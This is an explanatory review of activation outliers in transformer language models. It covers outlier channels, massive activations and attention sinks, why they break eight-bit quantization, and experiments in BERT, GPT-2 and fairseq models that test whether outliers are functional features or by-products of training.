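# Activation outliers in transformers: from an obstacle to eight-bit inference to a subject of mechanistic explanation

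## What activations are, and why one large value spoils eight-bit rounding

Activation outliers are numbers inside a trained transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current large language models, that are far larger than the numbers around them. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each input, unlike its weights, which are fixed by training. Most activations are around one or smaller, but a few reach sixty, and some reach several thousand. Engineers first knew these outliers as a nuisance because they cause attempts to run a model in eight-bit arithmetic to fail. The outliers gained wide attention after *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) identified them as the reason eight-bit methods failed on larger models.

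Explaining the outliers has taken longer than working around them. Researchers have described them as features that large models depend on, as by-products of training, as the result of attention heads that have no update to make, and as constants that the network stores in an unusual place. Throughout the literature, researchers ask what the outliers are, whether they are one thing or several, and which of these explanations has survived testing.

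### The parts of a transformer

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta on which much of this research relies, that vector has 4,096 coordinates. Each coordinate is a channel (many papers write "hidden dimension" or "feature"). The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, alternately attention blocks and feed-forward blocks, and every block adds its output to what is already there. This running total, one vector per token, is the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the rule for current models in a form that comes to this:

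H(next) = H + F(Norm(H))

Here H is a matrix with one row per token and one column per channel, F is the block, and Norm is a rescaling step that we describe below.

Information moves between tokens only in the attention blocks, each of which contains several heads. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to give that token a query, a key and a value. It then scores how well a token's query matches its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens by taking their dot products. Softmax turns these scores into weights by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The head's output for that token is the weighted average of the values.

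Because of the division, the weights always sum to one, so a head cannot set them all to zero. Even when no earlier token is relevant, it has to assign the full weight somewhere. Several of the explanations depend on this constraint.

A feed-forward block processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector, typically to three or four times its length, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original length.

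Both kinds of block need inputs of a predictable size, which the Norm step provides. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation. RMSNorm, which the LLaMA models use, leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply each channel by a learned gain. For a vector with the values 0.1, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.8, the root mean square is about 0.5, so RMSNorm (with all gains at one) returns roughly 0.2, 0.6, −1.0 and 1.6. If we add a fifth channel that holds 60, the root mean square rises to about 26.8, and the same four values become 0.004, 0.011, −0.019 and 0.030, while the 60 becomes 2.2.

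So one large channel shrinks all the others. The large value is still 75 times the size of the next largest, because dividing a whole vector by one number doesn't change the ratios between its values. Only the learned gains, which differ from channel to channel, can bring an outlier closer in size to the other values.

The original transformer normalised after the addition, computing Norm(H + F(H)) at each step, so the residual stream itself was rescaled to a standard size every time. This layout is called post-norm. Most large language models are pre-norm, as Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) note in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. In a pre-norm model, each block normalises only the copy of the vector that it reads, and nothing rescales the residual stream between blocks. If one block adds an enormous value to a channel, the value stays there until a later block adds its negative.

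### Rounding to eight bits

Large models take up a lot of memory. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters need at least 350 gigabytes at sixteen bits each. Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values, and using eight bits halves the memory needed. Rounding only the weights saves storage, but to gain speed as well, the processor has to multiply integers by integers, so the activations must also be in eight bits. Engineers call this W8A8. The activations are hard to round accurately, unlike the weights, whose values spread evenly over a modest range.

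The commonest rounding method is absmax quantization. It finds the largest magnitude in a set of numbers, multiplies every number by 127 over that magnitude, and rounds to the nearest integer:

integer = round(127 × value / largest magnitude)

Dividing by the same scale turns the rounded numbers back into approximations of the originals. For the four values from before on their own, the scale is 127/0.8, or about 159, and this recovers them very accurately. Adding a value of 60 lowers the scale to 127/60, or about 2.1, and the same four values are recovered much less accurately.

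| Value | Integer, alone | Restored | Integer, beside 60 | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.101 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 48 | 0.302 | 1 | 0.47 |
| −0.5 | −79 | −0.498 | −1 | −0.47 |
| 0.8 | 127 | 0.800 | 2 | 0.94 |

The 60 comes back intact. But the grid now has a step of 60/127, about 0.47, and any value within half a step of zero becomes zero. *LLM.int8() and Emergent Features* (Dettmers, 2022), the blog post accompanying the paper, reports outliers of about 60 in a model with 13 billion parameters. In its example row of ten activations, one is −67. Three of the other nine round to zero, and the average error is 0.12, against about 0.015 for rows without an outlier. A model repeats this rounding in layer after layer, so the errors accumulate.

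Eight-bit rounding has 256 levels. A channel whose largest value is a hundredth of the largest value in the matrix can use only two or three of them. Xiao and colleagues report a gap of this size between outliers and most other activations.

Using a separate scale for each token doesn't solve the problem, because the large values sit in the same few channels for every token. Each row therefore contains a value of about 60 and gets a scale of about 127/60, so 0.1 still rounds to zero. Separate scales would work well if the large values were scattered, since a large value in one row would no longer spoil the rounding in another.

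Separate scales for each channel would fit the pattern, and in simulation they do. On OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta, Xiao and colleagues measured average accuracy on four standard benchmarks:

| How the activations are stored | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sixteen bits | 69.5% |
| Eight bits, one scale for the whole matrix | 33.1% |
| Eight bits, one scale per token | 32.9% |
| Eight bits, one scale per channel | 69.4% |

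Unfortunately the winning scheme does not suit the hardware. When a block multiplies its activations X by its weights W, each entry of the result is a sum over channels:

Y[token, output] = sum over channels of X[token, channel] × W[channel, output]

A per-token scale is the same in every term of this sum, so the processor can add up plain integers and apply the scale once at the end. A per-channel scale differs from term to term, so the processor would have to apply it inside the sum, which fast integer multiplication does not allow. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels* likewise notes that low-precision multiplication allows at most one scale per row of X, and separate scales for each row do not help with outlier channels.

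The workarounds therefore target the outlier channels rather than the scales. Dettmers and colleagues multiply those few channels separately in sixteen bits, while *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) proposes a penalty on activations instead.

### A column, a cell and a column of another matrix

So far "outlier" has meant a channel with large values for every token, but the word also has another meaning. The table below shows a residual stream for four tokens and four channels. The numbers are invented, but they follow a pattern found in real models.

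| Token | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | **−48** | 0.4 | **1,900** |
| cat | −0.1 | **−52** | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| sat | 0.5 | **−45** | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| down | 0.3 | **−57** | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Channel 2 is an outlier feature dimension because most values in its column are large. Dettmers and colleagues count a channel as an outlier feature dimension if its magnitude reaches 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions.

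The 1,900 in channel 4 is a massive activation, one extreme value in an otherwise ordinary column. Sun, Chen and colleagues introduced the term in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) for values above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of their hidden state (the residual stream at one layer). In LLaMA-2-7B, they found a largest value of 2,622 and a median of 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 values qualified, all in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

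These two definitions can overlap on short inputs. In a sentence of sixteen tokens, one token is more than 6% of the positions, so a single massive activation could get its channel counted as an outlier feature dimension, which it could not do in a text of several thousand tokens.

Massive activations and outlier feature dimensions also cause different rounding problems. If one rounded that LLaMA-2-7B hidden state with a single scale, the value of 2,622 would make the rounding steps about 20.6 wide, and everything smaller than about 10 in magnitude would become zero. A separate scale for each token would confine this loss to the token with the extreme value. Per-token scales therefore help with massive activations but barely help with outlier feature dimensions.

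An attention sink does not appear in the table of activations at all. It belongs to the attention matrix, which has a row for each token whose output the head is computing and a column for each token that receives weight. For the same four tokens, one head might produce this:

| | The | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | **1.00** | | | |
| cat | **0.85** | 0.15 | | |
| sat | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.15 | |
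| down | **0.78** | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Each row sums to one, and the cells to the upper right are empty because no token can attend to later ones. Most of the weight is in the first column, even though its token, "The", has little bearing on what comes next. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*.

The amount of attention a token must draw to count as a sink is a convention. Gu and colleagues average the first column, which gives 0.86 here, and say that a head has a sink if the average exceeds 0.3. A model's sink ratio is the share of its heads that pass this test. On texts of 64 tokens, it was 99% for LLaMA-3-8B and 77% for GPT-2 XL, an older model from OpenAI. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a sink as a token whose column sum exceeds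 the average column sum by some large factor, for instance 1,000. Every row sums to one, so the average column sum is exactly one, and no column in a 64-token text can sum to more than 64. No token in such a text could qualify with a factor of 1,000.

The three objects are easy to confuse because they often occur together. The token with the massive activation, for example, is frequently also the sink. Papers also differ in how they use the terms. Sun and colleagues, in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, cite *SmoothQuant* among earlier descriptions of massive activations, though the outliers in *SmoothQuant* appear in every token. *G²PTQ* (2026), a quantization paper, discusses outlier channels and massive activations under separate headings. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, call the outlier feature dimension a "residual sink". They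 report a channel in Qwen3-235B that is both a residual sink and the site of a massive activation, whereas the 2024 study of LLaMA-2 found no overlap between outlier feature channels and massive activation channels. A result about one of the three objects therefore needs to be tested separately before anyone applies it to the other two.

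## The view that outliers are features large models depend on

Dettmers and colleagues had to locate the large values before they could make eight-bit inference work at 175 billion parameters. From what they found, they made a general claim about transformers. They call the outlier channels emergent features, which appear as models grow, reach every layer at about 6.7 billion parameters, and become critical to the model's attention and predictions. They base this claim on a survey of ten models and one experiment in which they set the channels to zero.

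### Eight bits for most channels, sixteen for a few

Vector-wise quantization, one of the two techniques that LLM.int8() combines, gives each token's row of activations and each column of the weight matrix its own scale. The processor can apply both scales after the integer sum, but the outlier channels still reduce precision in every row, as they do with per-token scales alone.

Mixed-precision decomposition takes those channels out. In each matrix multiplication, any channel that contains a value of magnitude 6 or more goes into a separate sixteen-bit multiplication, and the other channels stay in eight bits. The output is the sum of the two parts:

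Y[token, output] ≈ (sum over outlier channels of X × W) + (sum over other channels of Xint × Wint) / (a[token] × b[output])

Xint and Wint are the rounded integers, a is the scale of the token's row, and b is the scale of the weight column. In the earlier example, the 60 would go into the sixteen-bit sum, and the four small values would round as accurately as they do without it.

This adds only about 0.1% to memory use, because no more than seven channels qualify in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The open model BLOOM-176B needs about half as much memory as before.

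Dettmers and colleagues compared the methods on five models that Meta had trained with its fairseq software. They measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) on C4, a collection of web pages.

| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Absmax, one scale per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
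| Zeropoint, one scale per matrix | 56.66 | 16.24 | 14.76 | 13.49 | 13.94 |
| Absmax, vector-wise | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With absmax rounding, the 13-billion-parameter model predicts text worse than the 2.7-billion-parameter one. LLM.int8() restores its unquantized score exactly. Zeropoint quantization does better than absmax because it fits the grid to the actual range of the values, and most outlier channels are one-sided. If values run from −60 to 3.5, absmax still uses half its grid for positive numbers up to 60, so its steps are 0.47 wide. Zeropoint spreads the same number of steps over 63.5 units, which makes them 0.25 wide. Once decomposition removes the outliers, zeropoint no longer has this advantage.

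LLM.int8() also kept sixteen-bit accuracy on the benchmark tasks for OPT models of up to 175 billion parameters, while accuracy under vector-wise rounding without decomposition fell to the level of random guessing.

### Counting outliers in ten models

The method needs only the cut-off of 6. For the survey, Dettmers and colleagues added the other two thresholds defined above (a quarter of the layers and 6% of the token positions) to separate systematic outliers from stray ones.

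LLM.int8() set its magnitude threshold at 6 because keeping every value at least that large in sixteen bits stopped perplexity from getting worse. It set the other two thresholds, 25% of layers and 6% of positions, so that the smallest model would have a single outlier channel. These match the smallest GPT-2, whose one outlier channel reaches exactly those percentages. So the choice of thresholds determines where the growth curve starts, but not what happens in larger models.

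The survey covered four GPT-2 models from OpenAI, the five fairseq models, and GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. The table groups them by family, while the paper's appendix lists them in order of perplexity. "Median size" is the median magnitude of the model's most common outlier, and the last two columns are from the zeroing experiment described below.

| Model | C4 perplexity | Outlier channels | Layers affected | Positions affected | Median size | Top attention weight | Same, outliers zeroed |
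|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | 7 | 45% | 19% |
| GPT-2 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 | 45% | 19% |
| GPT-2 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | 6 | 41% | 18% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | 9 | 41% | 25% |
| GPT-J 6B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | 17 | 55% | 10% |
| fairseq 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | 23 | 32% | 24% |
| fairseq 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 | 39% | 15% |
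| fairseq 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 | 45% | 13% |
| fairseq 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 | 35% | 13% |
| fairseq 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 | 37% | 16% |

In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produces about 150,000 outlier values, all in only six channels. This regularity keeps the overhead of the decomposition low. It also suggested to Dettmers and colleagues that the layers were somehow coordinating.

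### Setting the channels to zero

They then tested whether the models rely on these channels. In one layer at a time, they set the outlier channels to zero just before the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and recorded the largest attention weight for each token. They passed the unaltered activations to the next layer so that errors would not accumulate. On average, the largest weight fell from about 40% to about 20%.

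In a second run, they let the altered values travel through the whole model, and perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%. For a model that starts at 12.45, that means a perplexity between about 87 and 137. As a control, they zeroed seven randomly chosen channels instead. The largest attention weight fell by at most 0.3%, and perplexity rose by about 0.1%.

This is the best evidence for the view. The 13-billion-parameter model has 5,120 channels, and without seven of them it is badly broken.

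### Sudden in size, smooth in perplexity

The growth of outliers looks abrupt when plotted against parameter count. Dettmers and colleagues report that between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers rises from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected token positions from 35% to 75%. (The appendix gives lower starting values, 62% and 28%.) They call this a phase shift and say it coincides with the point where ordinary eight-bit methods begin to fail.

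When they plot the same growth against perplexity, it looks to them like a smooth exponential curve, with "nothing sudden about emergence". On this reading, model size is only one of several causes of outliers, along with the amount and quality of training data, and any change that makes a model predict better should produce more outliers. A researcher could then forecast the behaviour of a large model from trends in small ones.

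The number of outlier channels fits the second reading well. As perplexity improves, the number often stays level but never falls. It does fall once as model size increases, from four in the 1.3-billion-parameter fairseq model to two in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2.

The shares of affected layers and positions fit the smooth curve less well. As perplexity drops from 15.9 to 14.4, 13.8 and 13.3, the share of affected layers goes from 64% to 52%, 62% and 100%. The share still jumps at the last step, and the smooth curve is drawn through very few points. A fixed cut-off can also make gradual growth look abrupt. If a channel's values rose slowly from 5 to 7 in every layer at once, the share of affected layers would jump from 0% to 100% when the values passed the cut-off of 6.

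### Dettmers's account of what outliers do

The paper says that outliers matter but says little about why. Dettmers offers an explanation in his August 2022 blog post, which he calls a more speculative version of the paper. He suggests that transformers have two streams of processing, one that learns features that explain the input and another that uses outlier channels to remove features that are noisy or irrelevant in context.

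Suppose a token's vector is 0, 1, −60 and 4, with the outlier in the third channel. A weight column of −1, −1, 1, −1 turns it into −65, and a column of four −1s turns it into 55. A softmax then reduces the first result to practically zero but keeps the second. A later layer can therefore switch off any feature through the sign of one weight, provided its weights are fitted to the channel and sign of the large value. This would make it useful for layers to share an outlier channel.

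Dettmers says that some layers use different channels for their outliers below the phase shift, and that all layers use the same ones only once a model reaches it. Above it, he reports, attention becomes very sparse and the network becomes more stable. The feed-forward blocks become so dense that less than 5% of their weights can be pruned without serious harm, compared with about 30% before. He concludes that there are "two types of transformers" and that researchers should not generalise from one to the other. If that were right, much of what they learn from small models would not apply to large ones.

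He asks readers to treat these additional findings cautiously, and caution is warranted. The average top attention weight is lower in the two models above the supposed shift (35% and 37%) than in the two just below it (45% and 55%), the opposite of what sparser attention would suggest. Attention could still be concentrating on a few tokens rather than one, which this measure would not detect. The blog post also does not explain how the removal mechanism would suppress a feature only where the context makes it irrelevant. An outlier channel holds roughly the same value for every token, so multiplying it by a weight adds roughly the same amount for every token, which can suppress a feature everywhere but not obviously in selected contexts.

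The paper and the post also differ on training. The paper conjectures that outliers make sixteen-bit training unstable beyond 6.7 billion parameters, because products of values near 60 can overflow the format. In the post, Dettmers expects models to train in fewer than eight bits if engineers handle the outliers separately.

The fairseq models are evidence against the first idea. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) reports that storing weights and optimiser state in sixteen bits during their training, at sizes up to 13 billion parameters, caused no loss of accuracy. There is some support for low-precision training. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight-bit floating-point arithmetic throughout its blocks and no loss of quality. This required a new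 architecture, and the model is well below the size at which Dettmers places the shift.

### What the damage can and cannot show

The zeroing experiment shows that a trained model depends on its outlier channels, but not what they are for. Every later layer was trained with large values in those channels, so removing the values disrupts them all. This would happen whether the channels carried information about the text, a constant, or a leftover from training that the other weights had adjusted to.

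Zero is a particularly severe replacement here because, in the 6.7-billion-parameter fairseq model, half of the values of the most common outlier lie between −44 and −35. Each value is the sum of the channel's average, about −40, and the token's deviation from it. Zeroing removes both. Replacing every value with the average would remove only the deviation, and would move half of the values by 5 or less. If perplexity then stayed low, the model would need the average but depend little on the differences between tokens. Dettmers and colleagues did not test this replacement.

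Researchers who study the parts of trained networks have since become wary of zeroing for this reason. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a model, not a naturally neutral one. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which zeroes attention heads in reasoning models, treats a large effect as evidence only that the model needs the head when the alternative is removing it completely. But zeroing does not always exaggerate a part's importance. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in the image networks it examined, setting units to zero did less harm than setting them to their average. The same paper warns that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes would probably damage a network badly, and zero is such a value for a channel that stays near −40.

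A related weakness of the control is that it matches the number of channels zeroed but not the size of the disturbance. Ordinary channels mostly hold values between −3.5 and 3.5, so zeroing one moves it less than a tenth as far as zeroing a channel at −40. A stricter control would push seven ordinary channels 40 units away from their usual values. That might well ruin the model's performance too, but it would not show that those channels had a special purpose.

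The attention result needs similar care because it measures the size of the largest attention weight but not which token receives it. A head that puts 40% of its attention on a relevant noun gets the same score as one that puts 40% on the first token, even though the second head may be using that token as an attention sink.

To show that the channel has a purpose, one would have to identify an effect it has on the output and then demonstrate that effect. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) claims that outlier dimensions have such an effect, which is to favour frequent tokens. This is a much narrower claim than that they form a second stream of processing.

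The dependence also appears in models below the shift at 6.7 billion parameters. Zeroing a single channel in the smallest GPT-2 cuts its top attention weight from 45% to 19%. The largest drop in the survey, from 55% to 10%, is in GPT-J, which is also below the shift. *BERT Busters* (2021) had already found outlier dimensions in BERT, an earlier and much smaller language model.

### Two different models on either side of the step

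The claim of a phase shift at 6.7 billion parameters depends on one comparison, and the appendix shows that it is a comparison between families. The 6-billion model is GPT-J and the 6.7-billion model is from the fairseq series. The second has about 11% more parameters, which is a small difference next to the others. EleutherAI gives the recipe for GPT-J on its model page, and Artetxe and colleagues give the one for fairseq:

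| | GPT-J 6B | fairseq 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The Pile, 402 billion tokens | Six English collections, 300 billion tokens |
| Layers | 28 | 32 |
| Channels | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Position information | Rotary | Sinusoidal |
| Software | Mesh Transformer JAX | fairseq |

GPT-J also runs its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel, whereas the usual design runs them one after the other. Any of these differences could affect outliers, and so could the training settings. Artetxe and colleagues used a low weight decay of 0.01, dropout of 0.1 and sixteen-bit floating point. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues, 2023) later found that low weight decay, dropout and that number format each make a model harder to quantize.

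Dettmers and colleagues present the mixture of model families as a strength, since a software bug cannot explain outliers that appear in models from three codebases. This is a good argument that outliers exist, but it doesn't help locate a size threshold, because the training recipe changes along with model size at the proposed threshold.

The perplexity reading has a milder version of the same problem. Most of the fairseq training text comes from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and so does C4. Familiarity with that kind of text probably explains part of the perplexity gap between the 1.3-billion-parameter fairseq model, at 15.9, and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, at 21.0. Ranking the models by perplexity therefore partly groups them by family. Within the five fairseq models, the number of outlier channels increases from two to seven, but size grows and perplexity falls together,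 so the data can't show which one explains the increase.

Within that series, the share of affected layers does rise from 52% to 100% between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, and the median outlier rises from 16 to 40. This is the most reliable evidence for an effect of scale, because Meta used nearly the same recipe throughout. But the series has no model between those two sizes, so the data don't show whether the change is sudden or gradual. The trend is also uneven at smaller sizes. The 1.3-billion-parameter model has outliers in more layers and at more positions than the 2.7-billion one, and the median outlier shrinks from 23 at 125 million parameters to 16 at 2.7 billion.

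The quantization failure also comes after outliers have spread to every layer. Vector-wise rounding raises perplexity by about 6% at both 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, even though outliers already appear in every layer at the larger size. At 13 billion, the increase is 32%. From 6.7 billion to 13 billion, the share of layers and positions with outliers hardly changes, but the median outlier magnitude grows from 40 to 58. Magnitude therefore probably matters more than spread, and the paper calls it the core reason for the failure.

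Outlier channels already degrade eight-bit arithmetic in the smallest fairseq model, which has 125 million parameters. This is hard to explain with any account based on scale. Vector-wise rounding raises the model's perplexity by 40%, from 25.65 to 35.84, and moving the outlier channels to sixteen bits brings it back to 25.83.

Later comparisons have often mixed model families as well. *LegoLM* (2026) reports that the dominance of outliers among a model's weights grows faster than its size, but bases this on small GPT-2 models and Mistral-7B, which differ in much more than size. Papers also define outliers differently, which makes their results harder to compare. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) identifies outlier channels by their variance and finds six in the small GPT-2, where using the thresholds of Dettmers and colleagues gives one. In the Pythia family, it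 finds 2 at 70 million parameters, 35 at 160 million and 11 at 410 million.

The prediction that large models will perform poorly under simple eight-bit rounding has not held in general. Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, repeated the test on six models with one scale per token and one per weight channel. Outliers harmed the performance of only OPT-6.7B. They did not harm Mistral-7B or the LLaMA models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Command-R, with 35 billion, lost almost no performance.

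All six models still had one or two main outlier channels, but the newer ones had smaller extremes. Large models evidently keep producing outlier channels without depending on values as large as those that broke OPT. A model trained with values of −60 may collapse when they are removed, even though another model of the same size can work without ever developing them.

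## The view that outliers are by-products of data, normalisation and the optimiser

Models of the same size can differ greatly in their outliers, so researchers have looked for causes in model design and training, including the text, normalisation layers, training settings and optimiser (the rule that turns prediction errors into weight changes). On this view, outliers start as a side effect of training, and the model comes to depend on them only because its other weights adjust to them.

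The earliest evidence comes from BERT, a model from Google that learns by filling in hidden words. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters and 768 channels. It is post-norm, so the last step in each layer is a LayerNorm, and the learned gain and bias of that LayerNorm set the size of each channel:

output = gain × normalised value + bias

### Removing two channels from BERT

*BERT Busters* defines a channel as an outlier if both its learned gain and its learned bias lie at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such channels, 308 and 381. Setting a channel's gain and bias to zero in all twelve layers changes only 24 numbers but erases the channel from every layer's output.

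The study used Wikipedia text to measure the effect on the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. As a control, it zeroed the same number of randomly chosen channels.

| Model | Numbers set to zero | Loss, intact | Loss, random channels zeroed | Loss, outlier channels zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
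| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

For BERT-base, this means the typical probability it gives the correct word falls from about 10% to about 1%. (RoBERTa is a later model of the same design.) GPT-2 large was less sensitive. Zeroing one channel raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, though zeroing six multiplied its perplexity by more than 300.

Removing the two outlier channels from BERT-base does more damage than removing the same total number of gains and biases chosen by size, because those in the outlier channels line up across layers. Zeroing the 24 largest gains, wherever they were, along with their biases, raised the loss only to 2.74. Choosing the 24 largest biases instead raised it to 3.42.

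The most important result for the by-product view is that a short period of fine-tuning repaired nearly all the harm from zeroing both channels in BERT. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and then zeroed the channels, accuracy dropped by 27.9 points from 84.1%. When they zeroed the channels first and fine-tuned afterwards, accuracy was only 1.4 points below normal. On a test of sentence similarity, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 1.6. This suggests that the rest of the network could supply nearly everything the channels held. However, judging sentence pairs is easier than predicting words, and the experiment doesn't show that the repaired model could still predict words.

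The location of the outliers also looks accidental. Two published versions of BERT-base have them in different channels and with opposite signs.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021), in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, studied the same model as an engineering problem. Rounding BERT's weights and activations to eight bits cut its average score on eight language tasks from 83.06 to 71.03. Rounding only the weights did not lower the score, which was 83.23.

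They then rounded all the activations except one kind at a time, to see which kind caused the loss of accuracy. On MNLI, accuracy was 42.67% with everything rounded and 50.35% with the attention weights exempt. Exempting the sum that follows each feed-forward block restored it to 82.56%, and exempting that sum only in layers 10 and 11 gave 81.24%. In those two layers, the output of the feed-forward block covers a far wider range than its input, and a single grid has to fit their sum.

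Only a few channels caused the wide range. Bondarenko and colleagues found that the extreme values tended to occur at the separator, the token BERT's input format places at the end of a sentence, and that these values led certain heads in the next layer to direct most tokens' attention to the separator. Storing 36 of the model's 161 sets of activations in sixteen bits restored the average score to 82.43.

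### Channels that dominate similarity but not predictions

Other researchers found the same channels while comparing word vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. If both gain a third channel holding 10, their similarity becomes 100/101, or about 0.99, although the first two channels are unchanged.

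Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each channel contributes to the similarity between random pairs of tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2, three channels accounted for 97% of the similarity. In two late layers of XLNet, one channel accounted for over 99%. That channel averaged 180 in the final layer, while the others averaged about −0.08.

They then set single channels to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the channels that dominate similarity made almost no difference. In *BERT Busters*, zeroing two XLNet channels raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4, but that experiment zeroed them in every layer, which disturbed every later block. Near the end of the network, few blocks remain to be disturbed. Zeroing the outliers only in BERT's last layer was also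 harmless. The models evidently need these channels more for intermediate steps than for the final prediction.

Many of the extreme values in this study occurred at full stops or at the first position. The massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B appear at the same kinds of token. Some of what Timkey and van Schijndel call "rogue dimensions" may therefore be early observations of massive activations rather than channels that are large for every token.

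### Position and word frequency as causes

In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) proposed that the outliers come from how the model represents word order. BERT and RoBERTa add a learned vector for each position to the vector for each token. In BERT-base, channel 557 held the smallest value in 96.6% of the vectors they collected, and the learned vector for the first position also had an extreme value in that channel. The channel number differs from the two above, probably because the researchers used another version of the model. They suggested that LayerNorm, which applies the same gains at every position, then spreads the outlier to all tokens.

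To test this, they trained RoBERTa-base twice from scratch, with and without position vectors. The model with position vectors developed an outlier in channel 81, which held the largest value in 82.56% of vectors. The model without them developed no outliers, but it also learned little. Its perplexity was 354.0, against 4.3 for the other model, because it could not tell one word order from another. It might have lacked outliers because it had learned so little, rather than because it had no position vectors.

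Later models provide evidence against position vectors as a general cause of outliers. GPT-J, for example, encodes position by rotating queries and keys instead of adding position vectors, yet Dettmers and colleagues found six outlier channels in it.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, looked for the cause in the training text instead. In BERT-base, the size of a token's values in channels 308 and 381 correlated with how often the token occurs in that text, far more strongly than in randomly chosen channels. For channel 381, the correlation was strongest in layers 4 to 6, where removing the channel also did the most damage. For channel 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but removing the channel hurt word prediction most in the late ones.

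Zeroing both channels also removed a pattern in BERT's attention where most tokens attend to the separator or to punctuation. Separators and punctuation are among the most frequent tokens, so frequency, outliers and concentrated attention appear together. The correlations alone cannot show which causes the others.

The same intervention made BERT predict common tokens more often and rare ones less often. This seems to conflict with the claim in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* that outlier dimensions favour frequent tokens, but it is weak evidence about what those dimensions do, because damage to any part of a model may have the same effect.

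To test whether token frequency causes outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three BERT-medium models from the same starting weights on text with different token frequencies. They fine-tuned each model on MNLI and then zeroed its outlier channels one at a time.

| Training text | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, most damaging channel zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
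| Separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separator after every sentence, many common tokens swapped for rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Flattening the frequencies nearly eliminated the damage, as the account predicts. But it also scrambled the text and produced a worse model, which the researchers acknowledge could explain part of the effect. The second row fits the account less well. If the separator's frequency mattered, making it about ten times rarer should have weakened the outliers, but the damage grew from 12.7 points to 31.8. The researchers suggest that this model had only one outlier and relied on it more heavily. The experiment also measures how much a model depends on its outliers, not how large they are.

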